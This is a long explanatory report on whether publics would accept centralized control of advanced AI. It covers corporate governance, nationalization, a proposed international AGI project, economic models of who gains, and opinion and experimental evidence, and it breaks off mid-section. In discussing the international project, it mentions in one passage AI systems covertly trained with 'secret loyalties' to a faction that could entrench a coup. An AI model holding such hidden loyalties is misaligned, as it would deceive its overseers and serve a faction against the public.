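# When a Society Would Accept or Reject Centralized Control of Advanced AI

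## What centralized control means, and the argument that people will reject it

Advanced AI is AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. Building it takes so much money and specialized hardware that few organizations try, and many of the leading ones, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are private American companies. Economists, politicians and AI executives disagree about whether everyone else will let so few people control the technology, and whether control by one or more governments would be more acceptable. Some argue that people will refuse unless they get a share of the money or power. Most of the evidence is American and may not apply in countries with different politics.

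### Ownership, decisions and hardware

Centralized control means that a few people, whether in a company, a ministry or an international body, decide how to build, deploy and price the most capable AI. Ownership of the systems (and so of the profits), the power to make decisions about them, and possession of the computers they run on can each be concentrated without the others.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the Ethereum blockchain, similarly separated the meanings of "centralized" in 2017, because people in his field kept using the word as a decisive argument without agreeing on what it meant. In an essay republished by the Foundation for Economic Education, he asked how many machines a system runs on, how many people or organizations control those machines, and whether both halves would keep working if someone cut the system in two. A system is often centralized by one of these measures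 but not by another. For example, a content delivery network runs on many machines that one company controls.

Anthropic, which listed on the stock market in November 2026, shows how far ownership, decision-making and hardware can be separated. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the arrangement. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide but no claim on profits, though they also own ordinary stock. A trust with a mandate to protect the company's mission holds another single share, with which it elects a majority of the directors. The public can buy ordinary shares, which carry a claim on the profits, but Anthropic warned in its filing that buyers "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Amazon and Google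 hold stock that carries no vote except where the law requires one.

Anthropic relies largely on computers that other companies own. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, found that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Its computing power comes mainly from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Google therefore supplies computing power to a company it partly owns but in which it has practically no vote.

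The definition depends on who has the power to decide. Ownership and hardware matter because they can give somebody a way to push back, as when a landlord without a vote declines to renew the lease. Formal power can also be weaker than it looks. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recalls that OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back four days later, and most of the directors behind the firing left. After a restructuring in 2025, a nonprofit foundation owns only 26% of OpenAI's business but can appoint and remove every director, and a safety committee inside the foundation can halt the release of a model. Altman or a delegate still makes the ordinary decision to release. The position at Anthropic is less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas,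 told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the release of a powerful but dangerous model to go to the board.

### Four arrangements

Control by a few rival companies, which is roughly the present arrangement, already counts as centralized because a handful of boards and chief executives make the decisions. Customers can still switch to a rival. Ownership of the hardware is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The leading AI developers use a smaller share. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world total at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used under half.

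No AI company is yet so dominant that its management makes all the important decisions. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gave three reasons why the American government might reduce the number of AI companies. Competition reduces the profits that fund investment, it tempts companies to take risks with safety, and a government racing China cares more about having the best model than about having several good ones. The remaining companies could then raise their prices, and a customer that had cut its workforce and rebuilt its operations around one supplier's AI would have little choice but to pay. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, presents this as a worst case.

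An appendix to *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organization Forethought, gives several reasons to doubt that the field would shrink to a single developer. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly the same as advanced AI.) If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both still cover their costs, so a second has a reason to enter. Antitrust law also makes a single developer less likely, and a government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best.

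Nationalizing AI can mean very different things. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer, who opposes state control, distinguished "hard" nationalization, which is outright ownership, from "soft" nationalization, which includes equity stakes and schemes to share wealth. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues for the hard kind, in which the state would own and operate the companies' product business. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed something softer, a 50% public stake in AI companies, with the proceeds going into a public wealth fund (a state-held investment fund whose returns go to citizens or public spending). That stake would shift control over the companies' decisions only if the shares carried votes and somebody used them. Kalash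 (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, observed that nationalization tends to begin with equity stakes, subsidies and dependence on government contracts. A company that depends on those contracts may take instructions from the state even if the state owns none of it.

The joint international project is still only a proposal. Forethought's draft *An international project to develop AGI* describes it most concretely, modeling it on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organization. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, the last four included because they matter to the supply of advanced chips. Members would ban all frontier training outside the project. Countries would vote according to their equity. The United States would get 52%, the other founders would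 share 15%, and 10% would be reserved for all countries in good standing. Later members could buy the remaining 23%, and companies could buy equity without votes.

With 52% of the votes, the United States could carry any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. No such majority could form without the United States, because everyone else together would hold at most 48%. The nine founders would hold 67%, just enough to outvote the rest of the world on major decisions if they all agreed. Forethought concedes that this underrepresents most of humanity. The plan is much less centralized in its hardware. Half of the data centers would be outside the United States, each founder would hold only part of the encrypted model, and the leaders of all nine countries would have access to kill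 switches. Forethought admits it is doubtful that the United States would accept the kill switches, and its fallback is to let each country destroy only its own chips.

### The case for a single project, and against it

The usual argument for a single project is that it would reduce racing. Developers who fear that a rival will build advanced AI first have a motive to neglect safety, and merging them removes the rival. Forethought accepts this argument but expects the effect to be modest. Regulation could also slow several companies, teams inside one project may still race each other, and competition sometimes improves safety, as when companies scrutinize one another's systems or publish safety research to look responsible.

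Pooling all Western computing power could lengthen the American lead over China and so allow time for a pause later. But it could also prompt China to pool its own, and a project that politicians had justified by the need to beat China would be hard to stop at the crucial moment.

Security is the next reason. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has copied the model. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could call on the government's best protection. But it would also attract heavier and earlier attacks, and if it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than several small projects combined. Forethought thinks centralization would make theft harder but strengthen the motive for it, and does not know which effect would be larger.

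Another argument for centralized control is that it would make oversight easier. A developer with even a temporary monopoly could slow down for a few months without losing its lead and hold back particularly dangerous uses, and inspectors would have only one organization to watch.

The argument against centralization is that the project could abuse its power. A lone project would have no competitor with the skill and incentive to expose wrongdoing, and no commercial need to sell outsiders its best systems, so the gap between insiders and everybody else would widen. It would also grow close to the government. Forethought worries most about secret loyalties, meaning AI that someone has covertly trained to serve one person or faction, and about a coup that such systems might make permanent. Designers could write in safeguards, for instance by letting many companies adapt the project's models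 and compete to sell them. But the project could drop these safeguards once it was strong enough, whereas a company can't choose to stop having competitors.

Another objection is that centralized control creates a single point of failure. Buterin's essay cautions that having several companies helps less if they share the same flaws, just as four jet engines are safer than one, but much less so if the same factory built the same fault into all of them. Rival developers that rent computers from the same few owners share a similar weakness. Even when projects are alike, though, having several makes coercion harder, because threatening ten people at once is much harder than threatening one.

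Forethought concluded in 2024 that a single Western project is probably bad on balance because it concentrates power, and that no one should be very confident of the opposite. It also held that the choice between one project and several matters less than whether the chosen arrangement is a good or bad version of its kind. Forethought's draft on an international project, published in January 2026 in *The International AGI Project Series* and described as closer to work in progress, is more favorable to centralizing because countries afraid of one another will insist on checks. The two positions are compatible. On both accounts, whether a single project is good or bad depends on whether anyone can still restrain it after it has become powerful, and a foreign government able to shut it down is a stronger restraint than a clause in a charter.

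### Acceptance and its lookalikes

Acceptance means being willing to let an arrangement stand when one could resist it. The investors who bought Anthropic's shares are a clear example. Lichtenberg notes that big investors have fought unequal voting rights for years, yet these buyers chose to take stock with no effective say because they wanted the returns.

Enthusiasm for centralized control means wanting to bring it about, which is stronger than acceptance, or merely putting up with it. The essay on Schneier on Security expresses enthusiasm for public centralized control by recommending state operation as the better outcome for society.

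People who are resigned to centralized control can seem to accept it, but they have stopped weighing the alternatives. Carvalho predicts that citizens will be so overwhelmed by the speed and strangeness of AI that they will hand large powers to political and technical elites. People who defer out of exhaustion may stop when they are less tired or angrier.

People who are unable to resist centralized control have not thereby accepted it. Carvalho cites research by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman on Chinese local governments, which responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems and succeeded in quelling it. The lack of protest afterward is weak evidence of what residents think. Distinguishing acceptance from inability to resist requires a situation where people can object with little risk or effort and some chance of success, such as a secret ballot or a market with a competing product.

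### The argument in five premises

Some people who run or defend the present arrangement already talk as if the public could reject it. In a June 2026 post, Altman argued against leaving AI to a handful of companies or governments, as Business Today reported in *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Euronews (2026) reported that Altman told Sanders he supported the principle of a public stake, though not one of 50%. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, disliked the Sanders bill but conceded that it resonated even with conservatives, according to Ma (2026). Alex Karp, who heads the data company Palantir, warned fellow executives that those who want to nationalize had the momentum, as Fortune (2026) reported. These statements don't prove that a public revolt is coming, and executives have their own reasons for sounding generous. The argument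 behind the worry has five premises.

1. By default, most of the gains from advanced AI go to a few people.
2. Publics and elites judge AI by what they gain from it and what say they have in it.
3. Those who object can stop it or slow it.
4. People can believe promises to share.
5. Some available remedy would share enough to change minds.

Elites here are people whose office, wealth or organization lets them block or advance a policy. The objection follows from the first two premises. The third gives it force, and the last two determine whether any concession could get people to drop it.

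| Do people object to the default? | Can they stop or slow it? | Is there a remedy both large enough and believable? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Not needed | Acceptance |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, and those in control adopt it | Acceptance, on terms |
| Yes | Yes | No | Refusal |
| Yes | No | No | Powerless discontent |
| Yes | No | Yes | Depends on the goodwill of those in control |

If people mostly judge AI by something else, such as physical danger or religious conviction, the argument gives no basis for predicting their reaction, and a generous dividend might not make them less hostile.

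The argument's opening premise is that, by default, the gains will not spread widely. If they do, the argument has a gap, but well-paid citizens might still object because centralized control by definition gives them no say. Anthropic's shareholders gave up a say in exchange for income, but they chose to do so and could sell their shares the next day.

The premises also depend on one another. According to the account Carvalho follows, European elites in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power largely to prevent riots and strikes, so the threat of refusal was often enough. If AI removes that threat, by replacing the workers who might strike and watching the people who might riot, it also removes a reason for elites to keep promises they have already made. People may therefore be able to refuse for a while and then lose that ability, and any bargain they struck earlier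 would have to survive the loss. The premises can also hold for some groups while failing for others. A senator or a rival business owner may be able to block a project that a dismissed clerk resents but cannot stop.

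## Who receives the gains from advanced AI

Suppose an insurer used to pay a clerk $1 to process a claim, and an AI model can now do it with 10 cents' worth of chips and electricity. The 90 cents saved could go to the model's developer, the owners of the chips and data centers, or the insurer's shareholders, policyholders and remaining staff. The premise that most of the gains go to a few people is about who gets that money if nobody passes a new tax or hands out shares.

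### Where the 90 cents can go

Suppose an insurer pays a clerk $1 to process a claim, and an AI that can do the same work costs its developer 10 cents to run. If only one developer sells such an AI, it can charge almost $1, because the insurer's only alternative is the clerk, and it keeps nearly all of the 90-cent saving. If several developers sell equally good models, they undercut one another until the price is close to 10 cents, and the insurer keeps nearly all of the saving.

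When chips or electricity are scarce, developers bid against one another for them, and the cost of processing a claim might rise from 10 cents to 40 or 50 cents. Most of the increase is rent, meaning income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use, and it goes to whoever owns the hardware. The leases Anthropic has signed will bring those owners income whether or not Anthropic makes a profit.

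The insurer can keep its saving only if its rivals can't copy it. If every insurer can buy the same AI and customers compare prices, premiums fall and policyholders gain. Fortune (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh both expect the AI boom to push prices down. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *Monopoly Profits, AI Arms Races, & the Mirage of Silicon Valley Platform-Oligopoly*, also expects users to gain massively, provided that chatbots end up serving them. But he doubts that new companies will displace today's dominant technology giants.

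Staff gain if they are hard to replace or well enough organized to bargain. An experienced insurance adjuster who can settle five times as many disputed claims with AI, and could take that skill to a rival, can ask for a raise. A clerk without that bargaining power may still gain as an insurance customer or from a few shares held through a pension.

### Whether developers can keep the profit

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two, such as railroad track between two towns. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued that AI looks like one. Training a leading model is very expensive and answering a question costs very little, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Its customers also generate data that it can use to improve the model and attract more customers.

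Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that training costs are large in dollars but small relative to the market. They compare a speculative estimate of $1 billion for training GPT-5 with roughly $5 billion for running OpenAI's models and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for 2025. A rival that spends $1 billion on training has a reasonable chance of earning it back.

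Imitating the leading models is also much cheaper than developing them. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a far better one for just over $5 million, although that figure excludes the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib expect such imitation to continue because the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months, and because performance rises so slowly with computing power that a model trained on much less is only slightly worse. User data also matters less than it did, because developers now improve models largely by having them practice on problems with checkable answers. A developer can therefore charge monopoly prices only for tasks that free, downloadable models can't yet do. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input for its o3 model and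 $1.25 for GPT-5, its more capable successor.

All this works only if customers will accept a model that is six months behind. Many will accept one for processing insurance claims, but a trading firm or drug company whose competitors use the best model may feel it has to pay for it too.

Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which world output reaches $672 trillion by 2045, about six times today's. Four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition is so fierce that they keep only 1% as profit, about the same as an American grocery store. Their combined profit would be $400 billion, or 0.06% of world output, and wealth might be more evenly spread than it is now. But Goldstein and Salib concede that a company elsewhere in the supply chain could capture the surplus. They cite two companies with large market shares, ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips,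 and TSMC, which manufactures the chips. They deliberately leave those markets out of their analysis, so their case against monopoly covers only one of the places where the surplus could go.

### Carvalho's two scenarios

Carvalho wrote in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model that anyone could download. He therefore worked out what would happen both with and without a "moat", or lasting protection for the leading developers against competitors.

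A moat exists if the best AI keeps requiring vast amounts of capital and secret know-how. Carvalho expects that the American government, anxious about China and desperate for growth, would then exempt AI companies from rules on land use, energy, intellectual property and data protection. It would also finance them, pick winners, and guard their models as closely as military secrets because the models could help somebody design weapons. He expects the companies to eventually merge with the intelligence agencies, the armed forces and the defense contractors into what he calls the "AI complex".

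Government backing would let these companies raise money more cheaply than anyone else, so they could buy up land, energy suppliers, chipmakers and makers of business software. Other businesses would have reason to join because companies inside the complex would get lighter regulation and state protection. Carvalho calls this process an "AI black hole". Profits would move inside the complex along with more of the economy, and companies that stayed outside would still face the price increases he warns would come once customers depend on one supplier's AI.

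State involvement would not by itself give citizens any of the money, and Carvalho thinks it could make the money harder for them to get. As AI replaced workers, income tax receipts would fall just when more people needed help. The government would then have to strike a deal with the AI sector over corporate taxes, which would give the sector influence over public spending. Other countries would be in a worse position, because an American AI company could charge its foreign subsidiaries for using intellectual property held in a tax haven, leaving little profit for their governments to tax.

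If the leading developers had no lasting advantage over competitors, small organizations could run AGI on their own computers. The leading developers could no longer charge high prices or threaten to cut customers off. Carvalho expects the profit to go elsewhere, probably to companies that sell applications built on the models. During the dot-com boom, investors expected suppliers of internet equipment such as Cisco to make enormous profits, but the big winners were Google, Facebook and Amazon. An application company that relied on AI agents could grow even faster than those three did, because it would hardly need to hire anyone.

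He also doubts that a market without a moat would stay that way. Even if training becomes cheap, running the most advanced applications may take a lot of computing power. A government could also create a legal moat by citing national security to restrict who may develop or use advanced AI.

### When competition does not help labor

Someone could agree with everything Goldstein and Salib say about developers and still expect workers to lose. With one developer, most of the dollar that used to be the clerk's wage becomes that developer's profit. Competition among developers can shift that profit to the chip owners, an application company or the insurer, but all of these are owners of capital. On this argument, competition among AI firms determines which owners get the money and returns none of it to labor.

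That argument is right about the clerk's wage but leaves out prices. If the insurers also compete, and nothing needed to run the AI is scarce, nobody can keep the 90 cents as profit, and it reaches the public as cheaper insurance. So the argument holds only if at least one stage stays scarce. Computing hardware is the obvious candidate today, because a handful of companies own most of it. That scarcity might not last, since Google, AMD and Intel are trying to take business from Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips.

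Cheaper goods are also a poor replacement for a lost income. A household gains from lower prices in proportion to what it spends, and a person whose pay has gone from $40,000 to nothing can't spend much. Workers would receive profits directly if they owned enough shares, but most currently don't. James Knightley, chief international economist at the bank ING, told S&P Global (2026) that the rewards of American growth increasingly go to corporate profits and to high-income households that own stocks.

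### Workers who gain and workers who lose

"Labor" is too broad for predicting who will object. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy with three kinds of workers. Replaceable workers, such as customer service agents and routine coders, do jobs that AI can do. Builders, such as machine-learning engineers, make AI but could also work elsewhere. The third group, which includes nurses and managers, neither builds AI nor competes with it, and its wages rise in line with total output.

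No employer will pay a replaceable worker more than the price of an AI that does the same work, so that worker's wage falls as AI gets cheaper. This happens even if the AI industry employs very few people. Builders' wages rise faster than output because AI developers and other employers compete to hire them. Retraining replaceable workers as builders raises the pay of those who switch, but it does not narrow the gap between the two wages, because having more builders lowers builders' pay, which makes AI cheaper and so lowers replaceable workers' pay too.

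A monopoly makes AI more expensive and slows its spread. The table shows results from a simplified version of the model without nurses or managers. In this version, replaceable workers and builders are equally numerous and equally important to production, and only builders can make AI. AI is four times as productive as when firms began to adopt it, and output before adoption is set at 100.

| | Before AI | Several competing AI suppliers | One AI supplier |
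|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 125 | 119 |
| Wages of replaceable workers | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| Wages of builders | 50 | 100 | 72 |
| AI supplier's profit | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Replaceable workers do better under the monopoly, where they lose 15, than under competition, where they lose 25. The monopoly is worse for the economy as a whole, and Jackson and Kanik conclude that every worker could be better off under competition if the government taxed the winners to compensate the losers. Without that transfer, a replaceable worker such as a customer service agent has a selfish reason to prefer the monopolist. Under the monopoly, even taking the entire profit of 12 would not cover the workers' loss of 15. In this version of the model, the profit is large enough to cover the loss only when AI is about 5.9 times as productive as it was at the start.

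The model has no separate owners of capital, so under competition workers receive all income throughout, yet half of them lose half their pay. Jackson and Kanik note that if making AI also requires scarce hardware, energy or land, the owners of those resources gain in the same way as AI's builders.

### A smaller share of a larger total

The labor share, the fraction of national income paid to workers as wages and benefits, can fall while workers get richer. If output, adjusted for inflation, rises from 100 to 200 while the labor share drops from 55% to 35%, workers' income rises 27%, from 55 to 70. All other income rises from 45 to 130, so workers receive only 15 of the extra 100.

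Workers would end up with less than they started with if their share fell below 27.5%, because 27.5% of 200 is the original 55. That threshold depends heavily on growth. If output rose only to 130, workers would need about 42.3% to keep their 55, and a 35% share would leave them with 45.5. These figures are totals for all workers, so if AI eliminated half the jobs, the people still employed would divide the 70 and the rest would get none of it.

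Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that an absolute gain is the more likely result. The average wage equals the labor share multiplied by output per hour of work. Automation that reduces the share can raise output per hour, and the wage rises if that increase more than offsets the fall in the share. They prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling every input doubles output, the labor share that produces the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that the actual share is above that level in the United States and in all eleven other industrialized countries they examined.

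They estimate that in the United States, a 1% fall in the labor share, say from 60% to 59.4%, raises the average wage by about 2.4%. They attribute 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. Most of the remaining growth came from better technology and more capital per worker.

This is good evidence that a falling labor share need not make workers poorer, but it is weaker evidence about advanced AI. The result assumes competition, and Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall too if companies used market power to push the share down, as in Carvalho's scenario with a moat. Average pay can also rise while the replaceable workers in Jackson and Kanik's model lose half their pay.

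The estimates also come from a period when machines were only moderately good substitutes for people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when employers switch more readily between labor and capital as one becomes cheaper than the other. Autor and Kausik put it at 0.92 for the United States. Advanced AI can by definition do most cognitive work, so it would probably raise the elasticity substantially, and we can't determine from 1954 to 2019 data how wages would then change.

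Autor and Kausik warn that democratic governments could become less stable if workers own little of the capital, even if their wages rise. They compare such an economy to mineral-rich countries run by monarchs or a few oligarchs, and treat Norway, which invests its oil money in a public wealth fund, as the exception.

### The American labor share in 2026

American workers received 52.7% of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the previous year, hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.4%. Nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose 18.7%. On a broader measure from the Commerce Department, pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income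 falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

Most of the decline happened too early for AI to have caused it. S&P Global reported that the nonfarm labor share averaged 62.4% in the 1980s and 61.7% in the 1990s, but only 55.5% since the start of 2020. *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, describes drops in the 2000s and another sharp drop after the pandemic. Economists have blamed earlier technology, globalization, weaker unions, demographic change and the growth of dominant companies.

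The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the labor share at 53.8% in the last quarter of 2025, so it fell 1.1 percentage points over the next three quarters. Even if AI caused all of that decline, it would explain only about a ninth of the fall from the 1980s average. AI could also have contributed before 2026, but there is little sign that it did. After correcting for the surge in customs duties, Joel Prakken, formerly chief US economist at S&P Global, found no decline in the more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Duties count toward the value of output but go to the government, so higher tariffs reduce the measured labor share even when employers pay workers the same amount.

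Studies of employment don't point clearly to AI either. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who found that unemployment had risen less in the occupations most exposed to AI. Iscenko and Millet found that job postings had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in November of that year. Prakken acknowledges that AI's effects may be hidden in a few vulnerable industries or may need more time to appear.

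## What surveys and experiments show about public acceptance

Many workers expect AI to take jobs, though the employment data may not clearly show this happening. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) report in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, whether or not they use it at work. That fear is a reason to dislike AI, but it doesn't show that a share of AI profits would change anyone's mind.

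The argument that people will refuse centralized AI rests on the assumption that they judge it by what they gain and how much say they have. Whether their support depends on who gains is a separate question from which controller they would accept. For example, a laid-off clerk might take a dividend and still not want a company in charge, while someone with a secure job might trust the company but resent how rich its owners are getting.

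### Polls, experiments and behavior

In late September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 people from a nationally representative panel, with a margin of sampling error of 2.9 percentage points. The poll is good evidence that Americans are uneasy, but weak evidence about why. People may answer "too fast" because they fear that AI will escape human control, because they fear for their jobs, or because they resent the billionaires who run AI companies.

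Pollsters can ask people why they object, but people tend to have several reasons at once. Someone who expects AI to take their job may also think it is dangerous and distrust the companies that make it. Pollsters can't tell from the answers alone which of these worries would be enough to make that person object without the others.

Experiments avoid this problem by varying one thing at a time. If researchers randomly assign people to read either that an AI will cut jobs or that it won't, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their answers must come from the text. A conjoint experiment does this with several features at once. People choose between two proposals whose features vary at random, and researchers calculate how much each feature changes a proposal's chance of being chosen.

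Surveys and experiments record what people say, which takes little effort, whereas resisting an arrangement takes time, money or courage. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in the United States, Germany and Italy in which about 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition on AI and automation, but only around 3% did. Surveys and experiments could also understate resistance, because someone who tells a pollster that AI is fine may feel differently after a layoff.

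### Jobs, privacy and prices

In an early conjoint experiment, Ehret (*Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, 2022) compared how job losses and ethical concerns affect which algorithms people want banned. In 2019, 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, Chile, China and India each saw five pairs of invented algorithms and chose which one in each pair should be illegal. The algorithms differed at random in seven features, including how likely they were to put the respondent and similar people out of work, whether they created new jobs, whether they collected data without consent, and whether they discriminated. Randomizing the features let Ehret measure the effects of job losses and privacy practices separately, whereas people in an ordinary poll may assume that an algorithm that destroys jobs also spies on staff.

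The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that respondents would ban an algorithm, compared with a baseline version of the same feature (for example, no risk of unemployment). An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
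| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7* |
| Collects data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3* | +9* | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4* | +2* |

(The Indian figure for unemployment is for a "somewhat high" risk.)

Respondents in every country cared about jobs. They gave about as much weight to new jobs for society at large as to the risk of unemployment for themselves and people like them. Privacy and discrimination mattered a great deal in Germany and less consistently elsewhere.

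Ehret also estimated how people would react to combinations of features. Germans would ban an algorithm more often than average if it took private data without consent, discriminated, weighed people against money, and worked in a way nobody could understand, even if it created jobs and threatened none. The British probably would too. An algorithm with none of these ethical faults that destroyed jobs and created none would be banned less often than average in Germany and about as often as average in the other four countries. These estimates seem to suggest that economic benefits alone would not win acceptance, but the first algorithm combines four ethical faults with only two economic benefits.

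The samples were also small, averaging fewer than 190 people per country, and came from online panels. The Indian respondents were mostly urban, educated men. Respondents had to ban one algorithm from each pair, so their choices don't show how many would have allowed both, although their separate ratings of each algorithm produced similar results. More importantly for the argument about concentrated gains, Ehret did not vary who owned the algorithm or who kept the profits. The closest feature in the experiment was which kinds of occupation got the new jobs.

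The public can also gain from lower prices. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (2024), Magistro, Loewen and colleagues asked about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States how fair it was for a manufacturer to introduce a labor-saving technology. One group read a news story about layoffs and pay cuts. A second read in general terms that some jobs would disappear, others would appear, and prices could fall. The third saw tables with randomly varied figures for jobs, pay and prices.

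Price had the largest effect on fairness ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 3.19 when the price stayed the same and 3.52 when it halved. Ratings fell as more workers lost their jobs or took deeper pay cuts, but raises for high-skilled staff made no difference. A monopolist that automates without cutting its prices may therefore lose goodwill as well as overcharge its customers.

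A conjoint experiment can compare features only over the range that the researchers choose, and these researchers offered a $25,000 car for $12,500, so the results don't show that people care more about prices than about jobs. Halving the price moved the rating by only a third of a point. That is less than the difference between the group that read a vague, reassuring description, which rated the decision 3.68, and the group that read only about layoffs, which rated it 3.23. Magistro and colleagues suggest that people who read the vague version imagined a better deal than the tables offered. On average, the tables showed the company cutting 100 low-skilled jobs, adding 67 high-skilled ones, and reducing low-skilled pay by a quarter.

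None of this changed what people wanted from government. All three groups liked retraining best, and restrictions on trade and skilled immigration least. People can evidently come to see automation as fairer without changing their views on how the state should help those who lose their jobs. Magistro and colleagues ran the experiment in March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and asked about factory technology, so it may be a poor guide to how office workers would react to advanced AI.

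### Wanting a share

People seem to mind inequality slightly more when AI causes it. In *AI-driven income inequality and preferences for redistribution* (Vesely and Amaris, 2025), 750 participants chose the income distribution they preferred in various scenarios. AI was a possible cause of the initial income differences in some scenarios but not in others. Participants preferred more equal distributions in the scenarios with AI, but Vesely and Amaris call the shift "not dramatic" and don't think it justifies a fundamental change in redistributive policy. The argument for backlash also requires that people would refuse to accept AI without a more equal distribution, and preferring such a distribution doesn't show that they would.

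Workers who see AI doing their job may think first about restraining it. Battiston and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment in which Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of a language model performing the task each worker did most often. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. If that result holds up, it counts against plans to win workers over with cash payments.

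In an earlier experiment, by contrast, Golin and Rauh found that telling workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs did affect how much taxation and how many handouts they wanted. The workers also said they were more likely to join a union. Most of the effect came from people who learned that their risk was higher than they had thought. The results may differ because hearing the probability of losing a job makes people think about paying their bills, while a video of the machine at work draws their attention to the technology. The two experiments differ in other ways too, so this explanation is only a guess.

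Using AI can make people both like it more and want more redistribution. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts and gave them work tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to. Those who used it were no more afraid of losing their jobs, saw AI as more beneficial, and were less likely to want the government to limit it. Yet they supported more generous social policies and placed themselves further to the left.

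Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these people expected to benefit themselves but worried about others who would not. If so, a politician can't assume that voters who want redistribution are hostile to AI. The experiment ran in July 2023, before most workplaces had adopted the technology, and all participants had already chosen to open an account. A worker who has just seen AI take over most of their job might react very differently from someone it has helped with an email.

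Some evidence from outside experiments suggests the same optimism. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* links greater exposure to AI at work in Western Europe with support for the mainstream right. The paper suggests that people expect AI to create different winners and losers than earlier automation, which mainly displaced labor.

Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a survey in which a plurality of Americans said that every citizen should own an equal share of robots and AI systems. An even larger percentage wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Even among Trump voters, more favored broad sharing than private ownership. Respondents also preferred a jobs guarantee to a universal basic income as a response to job loss, which suggests that many want work as well as money.

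But respondents give up nothing by agreeing that somebody else's profits should be shared. None of these experiments tested whether sharing affects acceptance. To do that, researchers would have to describe the same AI company to everybody, randomly vary whether citizens received part of its profits, and ask whether it should be allowed to operate.

### Beliefs and party politics

People also disagree about who will gain from AI. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, the political scientist Sophie Borwein and colleagues analyzed a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, which Caltech dates to November 2023. They asked how AI would affect things like prices, product quality and jobs. They then used latent class analysis, which groups people by patterns in their answers instead of by traits such as age or income, and found four groups.

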